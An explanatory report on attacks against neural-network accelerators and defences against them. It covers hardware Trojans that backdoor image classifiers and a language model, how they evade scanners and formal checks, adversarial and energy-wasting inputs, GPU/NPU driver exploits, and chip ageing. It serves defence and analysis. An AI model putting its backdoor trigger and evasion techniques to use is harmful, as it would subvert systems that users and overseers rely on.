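A Trojan has to stay inactive while the customer tests the chip, so its trigger must be something that tests are unlikely to produce. An input trigger is a pattern in the current input or in the internal values it produces. A sequence trigger requires several patterns in a certain order. An elapsed-use trigger counts inferences or time, and a trigger can also rely on transistor wear.

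Ordinary tests miss hardware Trojans because their triggers can be very unlikely to occur by chance or take years to activate. If a trigger requires 32 bits to have one particular value, a random value matches it about once in 4.3 billion tries. A 32-bit counter that counts images in a camera processing 30 per second takes about four and a half years to reach its maximum.

A Trojan's payload can change an accelerator's outputs, leak secrets, or slow or stop the chip. *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems* describes a Trojan for analog accelerators that switches off selected neurons' outputs and exposes the weights through the chip's power use. The attack recovered more than 90 per cent of the weights, but only in simulation.

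Clements and Lao were the first to apply hardware Trojans to neural networks. In a software simulation, they made a network misclassify one chosen image by changing the outputs of a few neurons. In the fifth layer of a digit-recognition network, changing about two of the 5,880 neurons (0.03 per cent) was enough on average. All other test images kept their classification. However, the attacker would have to show the device the chosen image to trigger the Trojan. Three later designs are more practical, because they either respond to a pattern that an attacker can add to many images or need no special input.

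### A backdoor entirely inside the chip

Warnecke and colleagues put the whole backdoor in the accelerator, a commercial Xilinx design for FPGAs, and left the neural network unchanged. The network, VGG-16, recognised traffic signs. The backdoor was meant to make the accelerator report a right-of-way sign when a stop sign carried a certain pattern.

The main obstacle was memory. The accelerator's on-chip memory has 34 banks of 2,048 16-byte lines, or about 1.1 megabytes, while VGG-16 has more than 14 million weights. The chip therefore loads the network in pieces, and a Trojan can store only a few replacement weights rather than a second, backdoored copy of the network.

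Warnecke and colleagues retrained only the network's last layer to find a backdoor that needed very few changes. They designed the trigger pattern to excite one neuron that feeds this layer, so that most of the necessary changes were to that neuron's connections. They also penalised changes during training and afterwards kept only the largest ones.

The kind of penalty turned out to matter because of quantization. Penalising the number of changes produced very few, but they were large. One unusually large weight can raise the scale for a whole layer, just as one unusual image can. If the scale doubles, an unchanged weight that was stored as 50 becomes 25. Nearly every stored integer then differs from the original, and the Trojan would have to replace them all. Penalising the total size of the changes avoided this problem. The table shows how many weights had to change for the backdoor to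 work 90 per cent of the time:

| Pattern's share of the image | Earlier method | Penalty on number of changes | The same, after quantization | Penalty on total size, before and after quantization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00% | 1,339 | 139 | 43,739 | 617 |
| 2.25% | 1,092 | 13 | 43,739 | 80 |
| 4.00% | 87 | 3 | 43,739 | 63 |
| 6.25% | 60 | 2 | 43,739 | 7 |

On the real accelerator, quantization weakened the backdoor, so changing seven weights was no longer enough for a 90 per cent success rate. Changing 30 weights gave 78.15 per cent, and the rate levelled off at about 83 per cent with 40 or more. Warnecke and colleagues give the 30 weights as 0.069 per cent of the parameters. That roughly matches the share of the last layer alone, which has 1,024 × 43 = 44,032 weights, so the share of the whole network is hundreds of times smaller.

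The Trojan sits where weights enter the chip. It compares the memory address of each load with a stored list and substitutes its own values if the address is listed. The model file and the external memory stay unchanged, so an authentication tag on the stored weights would still be valid. The circuit enlarged the accelerator by 0.24 per cent and took no extra clock cycles. Accuracy on ordinary signs was about 94 per cent, the same as for the clean quantized network.

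The attack requires someone to insert the empty Trojan during design or manufacture, and someone to obtain the network later and load the replacement weights, for example in a car workshop. Warnecke and colleagues loaded the weights with a new FPGA configuration file. A chip with fixed circuits would need a hidden programming interface, which they did not build. The pattern is also conspicuous because it covers a sixteenth of the image.

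### A backdoor split between model and chip

*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025), presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026, describes an attack split between the neural network and the chip. The attacker alters up to three neurons in the network so that their values become unusually high when a 3-by-3-pixel square appears in the image. One small circuit on the chip monitors these neurons, and another raises the score of the attacker's chosen class when all of them exceed a threshold.

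The watching circuit can be tiny because it does not have to analyse the image. In 32-bit floating point, every positive value below 8 has a stored exponent of at most 129, while 100 has a stored exponent of 133. If clean images keep a neuron below 8 and the square raises it to 100, the circuit only has to compare the eight exponent bits with a constant. The version with one altered neuron can work from the sign bit alone.

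The table shows some of the results:

| Network and images | Altered neurons | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success, model alone | Attack success, with Trojan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, digits | 3 | 99.1% | 99.1% | 0.1% | 100.0% |
| ResNet-18, traffic signs | 3 | 97.8% | 97.5% | 0.2% | 97.0% |
| ResNet-18, small photographs | 3 | 92.9% | 91.6% | 0.6% | 96.0% |
| VGG-16, large photographs | 3 | 71.6% | 68.8% | 0.1% | 93.0% |
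| VGG-16, large photographs | 1 | 71.6% | 69.0% | 0.1% | 100.0% |

The attack succeeded every time on all the networks when it altered one neuron. Altering three made it slightly less reliable but harder to find by inspecting individual neurons.

Amgain and colleagues estimated the Trojan's area and power by synthesizing it for a 45-nanometre manufacturing process, but they did not make a chip. The version for three neurons takes up about 100 square micrometres, at most 0.10 per cent of the area of any of the three accelerators they considered. It uses 0.024 milliwatts, which is at most 0.05 per cent of the power of two of the accelerators but 3.4 per cent of the power of the third, a very small design that draws 0.7 milliwatts. Their description of the Trojan as undetectable therefore seems too strong for small embedded chips, and they did not test any hardware detection method. The exponent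 check would need a different form in 8-bit accelerators, whose integers have no exponent.

Tools that scan models found nothing because the model behaves correctly without the Trojan. Neural Cleanse, for example, has no pattern to find, because the square changes the class only when the Trojan is present. Another scanner, MNTD, compares a model's features with those of known clean and backdoored models. Both tools also missed the ordinary backdoor used for comparison, so their failure is little evidence of a benefit from splitting the attack.

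Two tools that examine single inputs caught 81 to 100 per cent of images that triggered the ordinary backdoor, but did no better than guessing on images that triggered HAMLOCK's. Retraining did not help against HAMLOCK either, although it works against some compiler-made backdoors. The altered model already classifies images with the trigger square correctly, so retraining on them leaves the altered neurons in place.

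*How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (Amgain, Paria and colleagues, November 2026) extended the method to language models. Raising one class's score cannot produce a coherent reply, so the attack edits the weights to contain the unwanted behaviour, and the Trojan activates it by overwriting a few internal values. The Trojan detects the trigger by checking which value is larger in each of up to eight pairs of internal values. This check does not require unusually large values, which one detection tool could already spot.

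When a trigger word appeared, a model with three billion parameters refused 99.9 per cent of harmless requests with the Trojan and 3.3 per cent without it. The trigger can also be a word that the model writes, so checking users' prompts would not stop the attack. On an FPGA design, the Trojan added four lookup tables (small blocks of configurable logic) to about 233,000 and six one-bit registers to about 142,000. These figures come from design software, and the design was for a model with about 260,000 parameters, thousands of times smaller than the models attacked.

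### A Trojan from the design software

FINN-Tro targets FINN, the tool that Meyers used to build FPGA accelerators. The attacker needs neither the weights nor the training data. They change the tool so that it adds a counter and extra logic to the last layer, which calculates the class scores. This is still a hardware attack because it adds a circuit during design.

FINN can check a generated design by comparing its output with a reference. But Ahmed and colleagues point out that it checks one input at a time and resets the design before each check. A Trojan set to activate on the fifth inference therefore never activates during these checks.

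They ran six versions on a PYNQ-Z1, an inexpensive FPGA board. Each acted either on every fifth image or on every image from the fifth onwards:

| Payload | Digits, every fifth image | Digits, from the fifth on | Photographs, every fifth image | Photographs, from the fifth on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Trojan | 92.96% | 92.96% | 84.19% | 84.19% |
| Raise the score of class 3 | 76.20% | 10.12% | 69.80% | 10.00% |
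| Swap the scores of two classes | 89.67% | 74.74% | 81.38% | 68.97% |
| Lower the score of class 3 | 91.43% | 84.33% | 83.29% | 78.84% |

The figures are accuracies, and they agree with simple arithmetic. If every fifth image is classified as class 3, which is right about a tenth of the time, the expected accuracy on digits is 0.8 × 92.96 + 0.2 × 10, or about 76.4 per cent.

The Trojan increased the number of lookup tables by up to 6.7 per cent in the small digit network and up to 2.5 per cent in the larger photograph network. Relative to the size of the accelerator, that is much more than the other designs need. Throughput fell by at most 3.5 per cent. Reported power was slightly lower in all six versions of the digit network with the Trojan than in the clean one, so differences between builds evidently affected power more than the Trojan did.

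An ordinary accuracy test on the finished board would catch a Trojan that acts on the fifth image. Ahmed and colleagues chose five for the experiment and note that an attacker could choose a larger number. The experiment therefore shows that FINN's own checks are inadequate, but not that a careful buyer would be fooled.

### From the laboratory to sold chips

The designs rest on different kinds of evidence:

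| | Warnecke and colleagues | HAMLOCK | FINN-Tro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to the model | None | Up to three neurons | None |
| Trigger | Pattern in the image | Pattern in the image | Number of inferences |
| Payload | Replaces weights | Raises one class's score | Changes class scores |
| Tested on working hardware? | Yes, FPGA | No, synthesis and simulation | Yes, FPGA |

Tests on FPGAs show that such Trojans work, but they don't prove that someone could slip one into a mass-produced chip. Warnecke and colleagues expect their attack to work on chips with fixed circuits too, and say that Google's TPU has a similar architecture. This is plausible, since the same logic would fit into any unit that loads weights, but nobody has demonstrated it.

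None of these studies reports a Trojan in an accelerator sold commercially. Amgain and colleagues acknowledge that such incidents have not been widely observed. As evidence that the threat is real, they cite a backdoor that researchers reported in a military-grade FPGA in 2012 and the defeat of a security module in Cisco's network equipment. Neither case involved a neural-network accelerator, and the Cisco case involved a weakness that outsiders could exploit, not a circuit that a supplier had planted.

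The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because few buyers inspect their chips and a Trojan that acts rarely would look like a random fault. However, altering a factory's output is a great risk for an attacker, and easier methods might achieve the same effect. Warnecke and colleagues see nation states and multinational corporations as the main potential attackers, and military and aerospace systems as the most likely targets.

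### Checking the design before manufacture

Trojans are cheapest to find before the chip is manufactured. Random tests are a poor way to find them, as the counter and the 32-bit pattern show. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to cover every possible input.

A proof normally requires a precise statement of what the circuit should do. *A Golden-Free Formal Method for Trojan Detection in Non-Interfering Accelerators* (Duque Antón, Müller and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by comparing a design with itself. The method relies on the result depending only on the current input, as it does in many accelerators. The proof software takes two copies of the design, allows them to have different histories, and gives both the same input. If their results can differ, some part of the design depends on its history.

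Suppose a Trojan acts on every fifth image, and the software compares two copies of the accelerator, one that has processed four images and one that has processed none. Given the same picture of a 7, the first copy outputs 3 and the second outputs 7, which exposes the Trojan. The software can start from any internal state, so it does not have to simulate the earlier images. A counter that runs for years is therefore no harder to find than one that stops at five.

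Duque Antón and colleagues guarantee that their method detects every Trojan that appears in the design code and depends on earlier events. It found all such Trojans in the accelerators of Trust-Hub, a public collection of test cases, which include encryption circuits much simpler than a neural-network accelerator. But a Trojan that depends only on the current input acts the same way in both copies of the design, so the method would miss the basic form of HAMLOCK. Accelerators for language models are also difficult to check, because a language model's answers are supposed to depend on the earlier conversation.

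Other tools search for wires that almost never change, since a trigger is normally idle. The language-model Trojan was designed to use comparisons that are each true for about half of all inputs, so none of them looks idle. AI systems increasingly help write tests and identify what needs protection, but *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) concludes that using them in practice still depends on formal methods and on evaluations suited to accelerators.

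All these checks assume that the person doing them is honest and has the design code. Warnecke and colleagues object that a malicious designer or supplier would also be the one running the proof. A factory can add a Trojan after the proof is complete. Checks on the design also miss changes that an altered tool makes later, so developers should examine the tool's output as well as its input.

### Examining the finished chip

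An inspector can look for a Trojan added at the factory by removing a chip's layers one at a time, photographing each with an electron microscope and reconstructing the circuit. This destroys the chip and requires specialised equipment and skills. A clean result applies only to the inspected chip, not to the rest of the batch. If the inspector has the original layout, they can compare the pictures with it. Otherwise, they have to work out what an unfamiliar circuit does and whether any of it is malicious, which Warnecke and colleagues consider infeasible in practice. Some Trojans change only the electrical properties of existing transistors, which ordinary pictures of the wiring do not show.

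An inspector can look for a Trojan without damaging the chip by measuring its power, timing or radiation and comparing the results with those of a trusted chip. Clements and Lao warn that this works poorly for small Trojans, because chips of the same design also vary. On the largest accelerator in the HAMLOCK study, the Trojan uses 0.024 of the 186.7 milliwatts, or about 0.013 per cent.

A trusted chip for comparison may not exist either. If the Trojan came from the designer or a supplier, every copy contains it, so comparing copies won't reveal it. FPGA users have one advantage, which is that they can generate the same design with a clean copy of the tool and compare the code, where FINN-Tro's added logic would be easy to see.

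### Checking the model and chip together

Inspecting the model and the chip separately fails against HAMLOCK because neither contains the whole attack. Testing the model on the chip works better, but only if the test inputs include the trigger. Warnecke and colleagues suggest comparing many of the accelerator's outputs with those of the same quantized model run in software. Developers use this method, called differential testing, to find compiler errors, but it also misses a planted trigger that the test inputs don't include.

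A joint test for HAMLOCK could probably do better than random images. The altered neurons have to respond strongly to the square, so a tester could search the model for inputs that drive single neurons to extreme values, then run those inputs both on the accelerator and in software. A disagreement would point to the Trojan. None of the studies described here tested this idea, and the version for language models avoids extreme values. To catch Trojans triggered by counters, the tester should run the finished device for a long time without resetting it, though no test can run long enough to reach a trigger set for years.

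Amgain and colleagues propose that design software should check the path a compiled model takes through the chip against the chip's layout, but they leave the method to future research. Until such a check exists, customers can make the attack harder by having one company prepare the model and another build the accelerator, although the two could still collude.

### Monitoring the device in use

A trigger that testing misses must still act eventually, which gives a monitor a chance to detect it. Swarup Bhunia, one of HAMLOCK's developers, told Help Net Security (*A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*) that tracking a model's internal behaviour during operation can be very effective. He recommends combining this with inspection of the finished silicon.

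Such a monitor has to check values that the attack changes. HAMLOCK's payload changes only the final scores, so a monitor of earlier layers would have to detect the altered neurons instead. The monitor should also come from someone other than the accelerator's supplier, who could build it to ignore the Trojan. Performance counters would help little against the Trojan from Warnecke and colleagues, which adds no delay.

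Overhead is the main drawback for embedded devices. Warnecke and colleagues argue that checking neurons during every inference cancels the benefit of using an accelerator. Repeating a small, random sample of inferences in software on the host processor takes less computation. A device that repeats one in 1,000 will soon detect a Trojan that corrupts every fifth answer, but it has only a 0.1 per cent chance of catching one that alters a single inference, such as the recognition of one stop sign.

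Some protections work without detecting the Trojan. Warnecke and colleagues note that changing the order in which weights enter the accelerator would stop their Trojan from locating the ones to replace. A device could also run the network on two accelerators from unrelated suppliers and compare their decisions. This would expose any of the three Trojans as soon as it changed a decision, unless the other accelerator contained the same one. Using two accelerators doubles the hardware. The device would also need a safe response to frequent false alarms, because 8-bit models can produce different decisions on different processors even when both are working correctly.

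## Crafted inputs and unguarded controls: attacks through software

A hardware Trojan requires someone to alter the chip, but many attackers can only send data to an accelerator or run a program on the same device. Their attacks are intentional threats from software. Rowhammer is one example. Other attacks give the accelerator an input that makes it produce a wrong result or use excessive resources, or exploit flaws in the circuits and drivers that control it.

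### The smallest change that alters the answer

An adversarial input is an ordinary input with a small change that makes the network give a wrong answer. The accelerator does its arithmetic correctly, so error-correcting codes, checksums and fault sensors find nothing wrong. Rahaman, Chatterjee and Bhunia (2025), in *Runtime Detection of Adversarial Attacks in AI Accelerators Using Performance Counters*, define the size of the smallest such change as

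Δ(a) = min ‖p‖₂ such that t(a + p) ≠ t(a)

Here, a is the image, p is the change, and t(a) is the network's answer. The length ‖p‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels. A network's robustness is the average of Δ(a) / ‖a‖₂ over many images.

Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, adds a constant and labels the image "stop sign" if the total is positive. Brightness runs from 0 to 1, and one image scores 2. An attacker who shifts each pixel by 0.02 in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2. The score is then zero, so the classifier no longer labels the image "stop sign". The length of this change is √(10,000 × 0.02²) = 2. If every pixel has a brightness of 0.5, the image has a length of 50, and the ratio of the change's length to the image's is 0.04.

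Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels out and typically changes the score by only about 0.02, so choosing the errors matters as much here as with bit flips.

Real networks are more complex than this, so attackers search for the change step by step. DeepFool, a method from 2016, treats the network as a simple classifier near the image, moves the image towards the nearest boundary between two answers, and repeats until the answer changes. It needs the network's weights. Smith and Ingram (2025) write in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* that other methods need only the answers to repeated queries, and caution that attacks from academic papers may fail in real-world conditions.

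### Inputs that waste energy

ReLU produces many zeros, and some accelerators skip multiplications by zero to save time and energy. An attacker can cancel the savings with a sponge example, an input that produces unusually few zeros. As *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) explains, the network's answer stays the same, so an accuracy test would not reveal the attack.

An attacker can at most undo the savings from skipping zeros. If a share s of the values is normally zero, the accelerator does a fraction 1 − s of the multiplications, so an attacker can increase the work by a factor of at most 1 / (1 − s). With 60 per cent zeros, the limit is 2.5. An input that lowers the share to 30 per cent increases the work by a factor of 0.7 / 0.4 = 1.75. In practice the limit is lower. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, reports that the increase depends on how far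 the share of zeros can vary in a given architecture. An accelerator that never skips zeros is immune to this attack, but it uses full energy for every input.

Even a moderate increase in power consumption matters in a battery-powered device. If the accelerator normally uses half of a camera's power and its consumption rises by 50 per cent, the camera's total consumption rises by 25 per cent and its battery life falls by a fifth.

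The limit is higher for language models, because an input can also make them process or write more text. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* cites early work in which energy and delay rose roughly 30-fold for language models whose weights the attacker knew. In the same work, a single input raised the response time of a commercial translation service from about a millisecond to several seconds.

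Sponge examples can be easy to make. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) studies two ways of searching for them, one of which works without access to the model. According to the survey, uniform images can have the same effect without any search. A camera facing a blank wall might therefore waste energy by accident.

An attacker can also make ordinary inputs take more energy to process, either by tampering with the training data, as in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (2022), or by editing the weights after training. Spiking networks, whose artificial neurons exchange brief pulses, are vulnerable too, because their hardware saves energy when few neurons fire. The survey cites attacks that raised these networks' energy use by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2.

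The safest response is to choose the battery, cooling and time limits for an input with no zeros. That gives up part of the benefit of skipping zeros, so a designer might instead monitor the share of zeros and process fewer images per second when it drops.

### Counting events inside the accelerator

Rahaman and colleagues propose a monitor called SAMURAI that looks for adversarial inputs by their effects inside the accelerator. Ordinary processors already have performance counters, which are registers that count events such as memory accesses. SAMURAI adds counters for neural networks, and a small machine-learning model on the chip examines the results. The counters record:

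- the number and share of zeros in each layer's output
- the average, largest and smallest values in dense layers, where every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer
- the number of arithmetic operations in each layer and their speed
- the entropy of the outputs, which measures how evenly the probability is spread
- the number of images processed per second

Entropy is H = −Σ P(aᵢ) log P(aᵢ). Using base-2 logarithms, two classes with probabilities of 50 per cent each give an entropy of 1, while probabilities of 97 and 3 per cent give about 0.19. Some of the other counts are less informative, such as the number of multiplications in a layer, which is the same for every image unless the accelerator skips zeros.

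Rahaman and colleagues ran three image classifiers (VGG-16, ResNet-18 and AlexNet) on handwritten digits and two sets of small colour photographs, then altered the images with DeepFool and ran the classifiers again. They trained the detector on the counter records from both runs, labelled by whether the image was clean or adversarial.

The paper tests six types of detector on each of the nine combinations of network and images. Accuracy ranged from 90 to 98 per cent, though the paper summarises it as up to 97 per cent. An LSTM, a neural network designed for sequences, scored 96 to 98 per cent. Even logistic regression, which only converts a weighted sum of the counts to a probability, scored 91 to 95 per cent, so DeepFool evidently leaves clear traces in the counters.

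One reason may be that DeepFool stops as soon as the predicted class changes, when two classes are almost tied. The detector may have learned to recognise near-ties instead of attacks in general. An attacker could remove the near-tie by changing the image slightly more, so that it lies well past the decision boundary.

A detector with high accuracy can also raise many false alarms. Suppose the detector classifies 97 per cent of both clean and adversarial images correctly, and one image in 10,000 is adversarial. Among 10,000 images, it would raise about 300 false alarms and at most one true alarm. With a camera that processes 30 images a second, it would raise more than 3,000 false alarms an hour, too many to stop the device for each one.

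The paper gives the time overhead as 3.9 to 20.7 per cent, but it divides the added time by the new total instead of the original time. Relative to the original time, the overhead is 4.1 to 26.1 per cent and is highest for ResNet-101, the deepest network. For ResNet-34, the time per image rose from 1.05 to 1.269 seconds, an increase of 20.9 per cent that the paper lists as 17.3 per cent. The figures may not apply to a real chip, because the researchers collected the counts through software hooks. The paper gives no figures for chip area or energy.

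The biggest weakness is that DeepFool produced all the adversarial images for training and testing, and nobody tried to evade the detector. An attacker who knows how the detector works can search for a change that fools the classifier while keeping the counts of zeros and operations normal. Such changes probably exist, since a wrong answer does not require unusual counts.

The counters look more promising against energy-wasting inputs, although Rahaman and colleagues did not test this. A sponge example that defeats zero-skipping wastes energy only by reducing the number of zeros, so an attacker cannot keep that number normal without giving up the attack. The survey of latency attacks also suggests monitoring the number of zeros.

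Performance counters can also leak information. *SoK: A Systems Perspective on Compound AI Threats and Countermeasures* lists them among the measurements that attackers can use to infer a model's weights and architecture. As with voltage sensors, other programs should be able to read only the alarm, not the counter values.

### Control requests without a privilege check

Smith and Ingram argue that an attacker who already has access to a system can often do harm more easily through conventional hacking than through adversarial inputs. An accelerator's control registers are an obvious target because they determine which commands it runs and which memory it uses.

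*AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* tests the module that receives control requests in NVIDIA's open accelerator design. The module reads each request's address and forwards the request to the right internal unit. A request has 50 bits: 32 for data, 16 for the address, one to distinguish reads from writes, and one to show whether the sender expects a reply to a write. None of these bits identifies the sender or its privileges, so the module has no basis for refusing a request.

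The researchers used AI tools to plan the tests and then simulated the module's circuits. They sent 31 requests:

| Test | Requests | Forwarded |
|---|---|---|
| Write to a memory interface | 1 | 1 |
| Write to three other units that handle data transfers | 3 | 3 |
| Read from the memory interface | 1 | 1 |
| Write to every unit and to one unused address | 18 | 17 |
| Rapid series of writes to the memory interface | 8 | 8 |

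The module forwarded 30 of the 31 requests without a privilege check. It also accepted the last one, but sent it to an internal placeholder because the address belonged to no unit. The module forwarded every request with a valid address, so 30 in 31 is not a failure rate, and more tests of the same kind would presumably have given the same result.

The study examines one module in isolation, so it does not show that any product is vulnerable. In a finished chip, the surrounding circuits may allow only the operating system's driver to send control requests, in which case the module needs no check of its own.

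The missing check becomes a system flaw if untrusted software can reach the module. This could happen if a chip maker connects the control bus to a processor that runs other companies' programs, or if the driver passes on an app's requests unchecked. An attacker might then redirect the accelerator's memory transfers to expose or overwrite weights and results. The study did not test these effects.

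It suggests three remedies. The chip maker can block unauthorised requests before they reach the module, add the sender's identity or privileges to each request, or have the module accept a request only after an authorisation check. The first is probably the easiest for a company that buys a finished design, because it leaves the accelerator unchanged. But all three depend on knowing which software to trust, and none would stop an attacker who had taken over the driver.

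### Driver flaws in phones

A driver has to accept requests from ordinary apps, yet it usually runs in the kernel, the most privileged part of the operating system, so a mistake in it can give an app control of the whole device. Google reports in *Further Hardening Android GPUs* (2025) that most Android attacks exploiting kernel drivers since 2021 have targeted the GPU. It also describes work with Arm to protect the driver for Arm's Mali GPUs.

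Qualcomm's *June 2025 Security Bulletin* (2025) lists a real flaw that resembles the missing check in NVIDIA's design. CVE-2025-21479 let unauthorised commands run in the microcode (low-level control software) of Adreno GPUs, which could corrupt memory. Qualcomm warned that attackers might already be using this and two other graphics flaws against selected targets.

Attackers later used one of the other two, CVE-2025-27038, in a much larger campaign. The Hacker News describes it as a use-after-free flaw that can occur when Chrome draws graphics with the Adreno driver. In this kind of flaw, a program releases a block of memory but later uses it by mistake. If an attacker has filled the block with their own data in the meantime, the program may treat that data as its own.

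*Poisoned Source*, a November 2026 report by the security company Sekoia, attributes the campaign to APT29, a group widely believed to work for Russia's foreign intelligence service. Sharma (2026) explains in *Hackers used Chrome and Snapdragon GPU flaws to hack Android phones* that a victim only had to open an infected web page in an outdated version of Chrome. A browser flaw let the attackers run code inside Chrome's sandbox, which isolates web pages from the rest of the phone, and the driver flaw let them break out. The attackers stole cookies, saved logins, browsing history and Wi-Fi passwords.

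The fix had been available for more than a year:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Qualcomm receives a report of the driver flaw |
| May 2025 | Qualcomm sends patches to phone makers |
| June 2025 | Qualcomm warns that attackers may be exploiting the flaw |
| August 2025 | Google includes the fix in its Android updates |
| August to September 2026 | Attackers spread malicious code through a web analytics service |

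The August 2025 date comes from *Google fixed two Qualcomm bugs that were actively exploited in the wild* (Paganini, 2025). *Russian state-linked hackers target iPhone, Android devices in zero-click espionage campaign* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the attacks would not have worked on fully updated phones and that nobody has established how many phones the group compromised.

None of these reports mentions an attack on a neural network, but an attacker who controls the kernel could probably read a network's weights and inputs or change its results, whichever chip runs it. NPU drivers have had serious flaws too. WA SOC's *Samsung Mobile Devices Use-After-Free Vulnerability* (2023), an advisory from Western Australia's government, describes a flaw in some Samsung phones' NPU driver that let attackers write to memory and run their own code. Samsung fixed it in January 2022, but the US cybersecurity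 agency CISA added it to its list of exploited flaws in September 2023.

In these cases, an attacker deliberately exploits an unintentional mistake, such as a programming error in the driver. The attack comes through software even when the mistake is in a circuit, such as a missing privilege check.

### Restricting access to the driver

Restricting access to a driver can keep attackers from reaching unknown flaws, which updates can't fix. Google and Arm sorted the Mali GPU driver's commands into three classes. Ordinary apps can use the commands they need for normal operation, only developers' tools can use those for measuring performance, and no production app can use commands that are outdated or meant for developing the GPU itself. Google first logged which apps would lose access, then applied the restrictions by default, with exceptions for developers. The Android Open Source Project's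 *GPU syscall filtering* documents a version that other device makers can adopt.

This approach is limited because apps still need the normal commands. The Adreno flaw in the 2026 campaign could occur while Chrome drew ordinary graphics, so blocking only developers' commands would probably not have prevented the attack.

Isolation limits what an attacker can do after exploiting a flaw. APT29 got past Chrome's sandbox only after finding a second flaw. An IOMMU can restrict an accelerator's memory transfers to the regions that the current job needs. A malicious control request could not then make the accelerator read another program's memory. However, the kernel normally configures the IOMMU, so this protection fails if the attacker controls the kernel.

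A camera that runs only its manufacturer's software has less need to separate apps, but it still needs updates because network connections and image files can carry an attack. The camera may stay in use long after its manufacturer stops fixing the driver.

### Signed models

A model file can contain an attack, because some formats let a file run code as soon as a program loads it. Smith and Ingram report that researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, in early 2024, and that others were still appearing a year later. They recommend checking where a model comes from, using the safe loading modes that many AI libraries offer, and testing the model on an isolated system before using it.

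A published checksum helps detect changes, but an attacker who can replace both the model and the checksum can make them match. A digital signature is stronger because the developer signs the model with a private key and the device checks the signature with a public one. Someone who opens the device and copies the public key still cannot sign a false model. An authentication tag lacks this advantage because the device must store the secret key that creates the tag.

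For an embedded accelerator, the signature should cover the compiled weights and the command stream, since these are what the chip uses. A valid signature proves who approved the model but not that the model is harmless, so a developer can unknowingly sign a backdoored model. A check at loading time also misses later changes, such as bit flips from Rowhammer.

Old versions are another weakness. Smith and Ingram describe how Keras, a popular AI library, added protection against malicious code in model files but still loaded older files with the vulnerable method. An old signed model or driver can cause the same problem because its signature remains valid after the developer fixes the flaw, so the device should also store the lowest version number it will accept and raise that number after each security update.

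## Chip ageing as accident and as attack

Transistors slow down with use. This ageing is normally an unintended hardware threat, but a mistake in the software that sets a chip's voltage can speed it up. An attacker can also speed it up by altering the chip's wiring or running a program designed to wear it out. Ageing therefore belongs in all four groups of the classification, and the physical damage is much the same in each.

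### How transistors slow down

Logic gates contain two kinds of transistor, PMOS and NMOS. A PMOS transistor is on when its input is 0. While it is on, defects form beneath its gate and trap charge, which raises its threshold voltage, the voltage it needs to switch. Engineers call this negative bias temperature instability (NBTI). Heat and high voltage speed it up, and part of the damage heals when the input returns to 1. Transistors can also age when fast-moving charges lodge in the insulating layer under the gate. That layer can eventually break down, which destroys the transistor.

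Sarmadi, Surabhi and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Term and Short-Term Transistor Aging in Deep Neural Networks*, put the rise in threshold voltage at about 50 millivolts over ten years. In their approximation, a transistor's delay is proportional to

1 / (supply voltage − threshold voltage)

If the supply is 0.8 volts and the threshold rises from 0.45 to 0.50, the difference between them falls from 0.35 to 0.30 and the transistor becomes about 17 per cent slower. With a supply of 0.6 volts, the difference falls from 0.15 to 0.10 and the transistor becomes 50 per cent slower. The same wear therefore slows the transistor more in a low-power mode.

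Most of the damage happens early. Wu and Marculescu's *Joint Logic Restructuring and Pin Reordering against NBTI-Induced Performance Degradation* uses a model in which a transistor's threshold voltage rises roughly with the sixth root of the time it has spent switched on. One year causes about 68 per cent of the damage of ten (0.1^(1/6) ≈ 0.68). Because damage grows so slowly after that, a little extra wear can bring failure forward by years. A path that always has 10 per cent more damage than normal reaches its limit 44 per cent sooner (1 / 1.1⁶ ≈ 0.56).

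A worn path fails as a path does during a clock glitch, because its signal arrives too late. Designers therefore run the clock slightly slower than a new chip would allow. Karimi, Kanuparthi and colleagues (2015), in *MAGIC*, give the usual margin as 5 to 10 per cent.

### What ordinary ageing does to accuracy

Sarmadi and colleagues simulated a small four-layer digit-recognition network in which every neuron had its own circuit. They ran it with no timing margin and expressed ageing as the share of time the transistors spend under stress, so 100 per cent is the worst case. At 0.8 volts, accuracy fell by 30 per cent at an ageing level of 30 per cent, and by up to 70 per cent at a level of 35 per cent. At 0.6 volts, it fell by 55 per cent at a level of 20 per cent.

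The drop is sudden because late signals mostly corrupt the high bits of a number, and the errors build up from layer to layer. Sarmadi and colleagues kept accuracy stable almost to the end of the chip's life by lengthening the clock period at 0.8 volts by 2.7 per cent, from 0.185 to 0.190 nanoseconds. Retraining the network with noise that imitated the errors of aged circuits also raised accuracy, by about 52 per cent at an ageing level of 45.

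These results show how abruptly a network can fail, but not how often products fail, since commercial chips have margins. Choosing the margin is difficult, however. Kundu and colleagues point out that ageing depends on how a chip is used, so nobody can estimate it accurately when the chip is new. They add that ageing can also make on-chip weight memory less stable and flip bits in it.

### Processors that aged by mistake

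Premature ageing has occurred in Intel's 13th and 14th generation desktop processors, which are general-purpose processors rather than accelerators but age by the same physics. According to Hannaford's *Intel Core 13th and 14th Gen Desktop Instability Root Cause Update*, the wear affected a circuit that distributes the clock signal and is particularly vulnerable to high voltage and temperature.

Hannaford lists four conditions that could cause the problem. The first was motherboard settings that exceeded Intel's power guidance. In the second, microcode allowed high performance at high temperatures, and in the third, it requested high voltages too often and for too long. In the fourth, microcode and the BIOS, the software that starts the computer, raised the voltage when the processor was idle or lightly loaded. Most of the causes were therefore unintended threats from software, although the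 damage was in the hardware.

Intel's *Link to Summary Article for Gen 13/14 K-SKU Desktop Processors* reports that Intel analysed returned processors and traced the excess voltage to a microcode algorithm. Intel also found that affected processors needed a higher minimum voltage across several cores, and that periods of excess voltage had a cumulative effect. It offered a 1.55-volt limit as a preventive measure for processors not yet showing symptoms.

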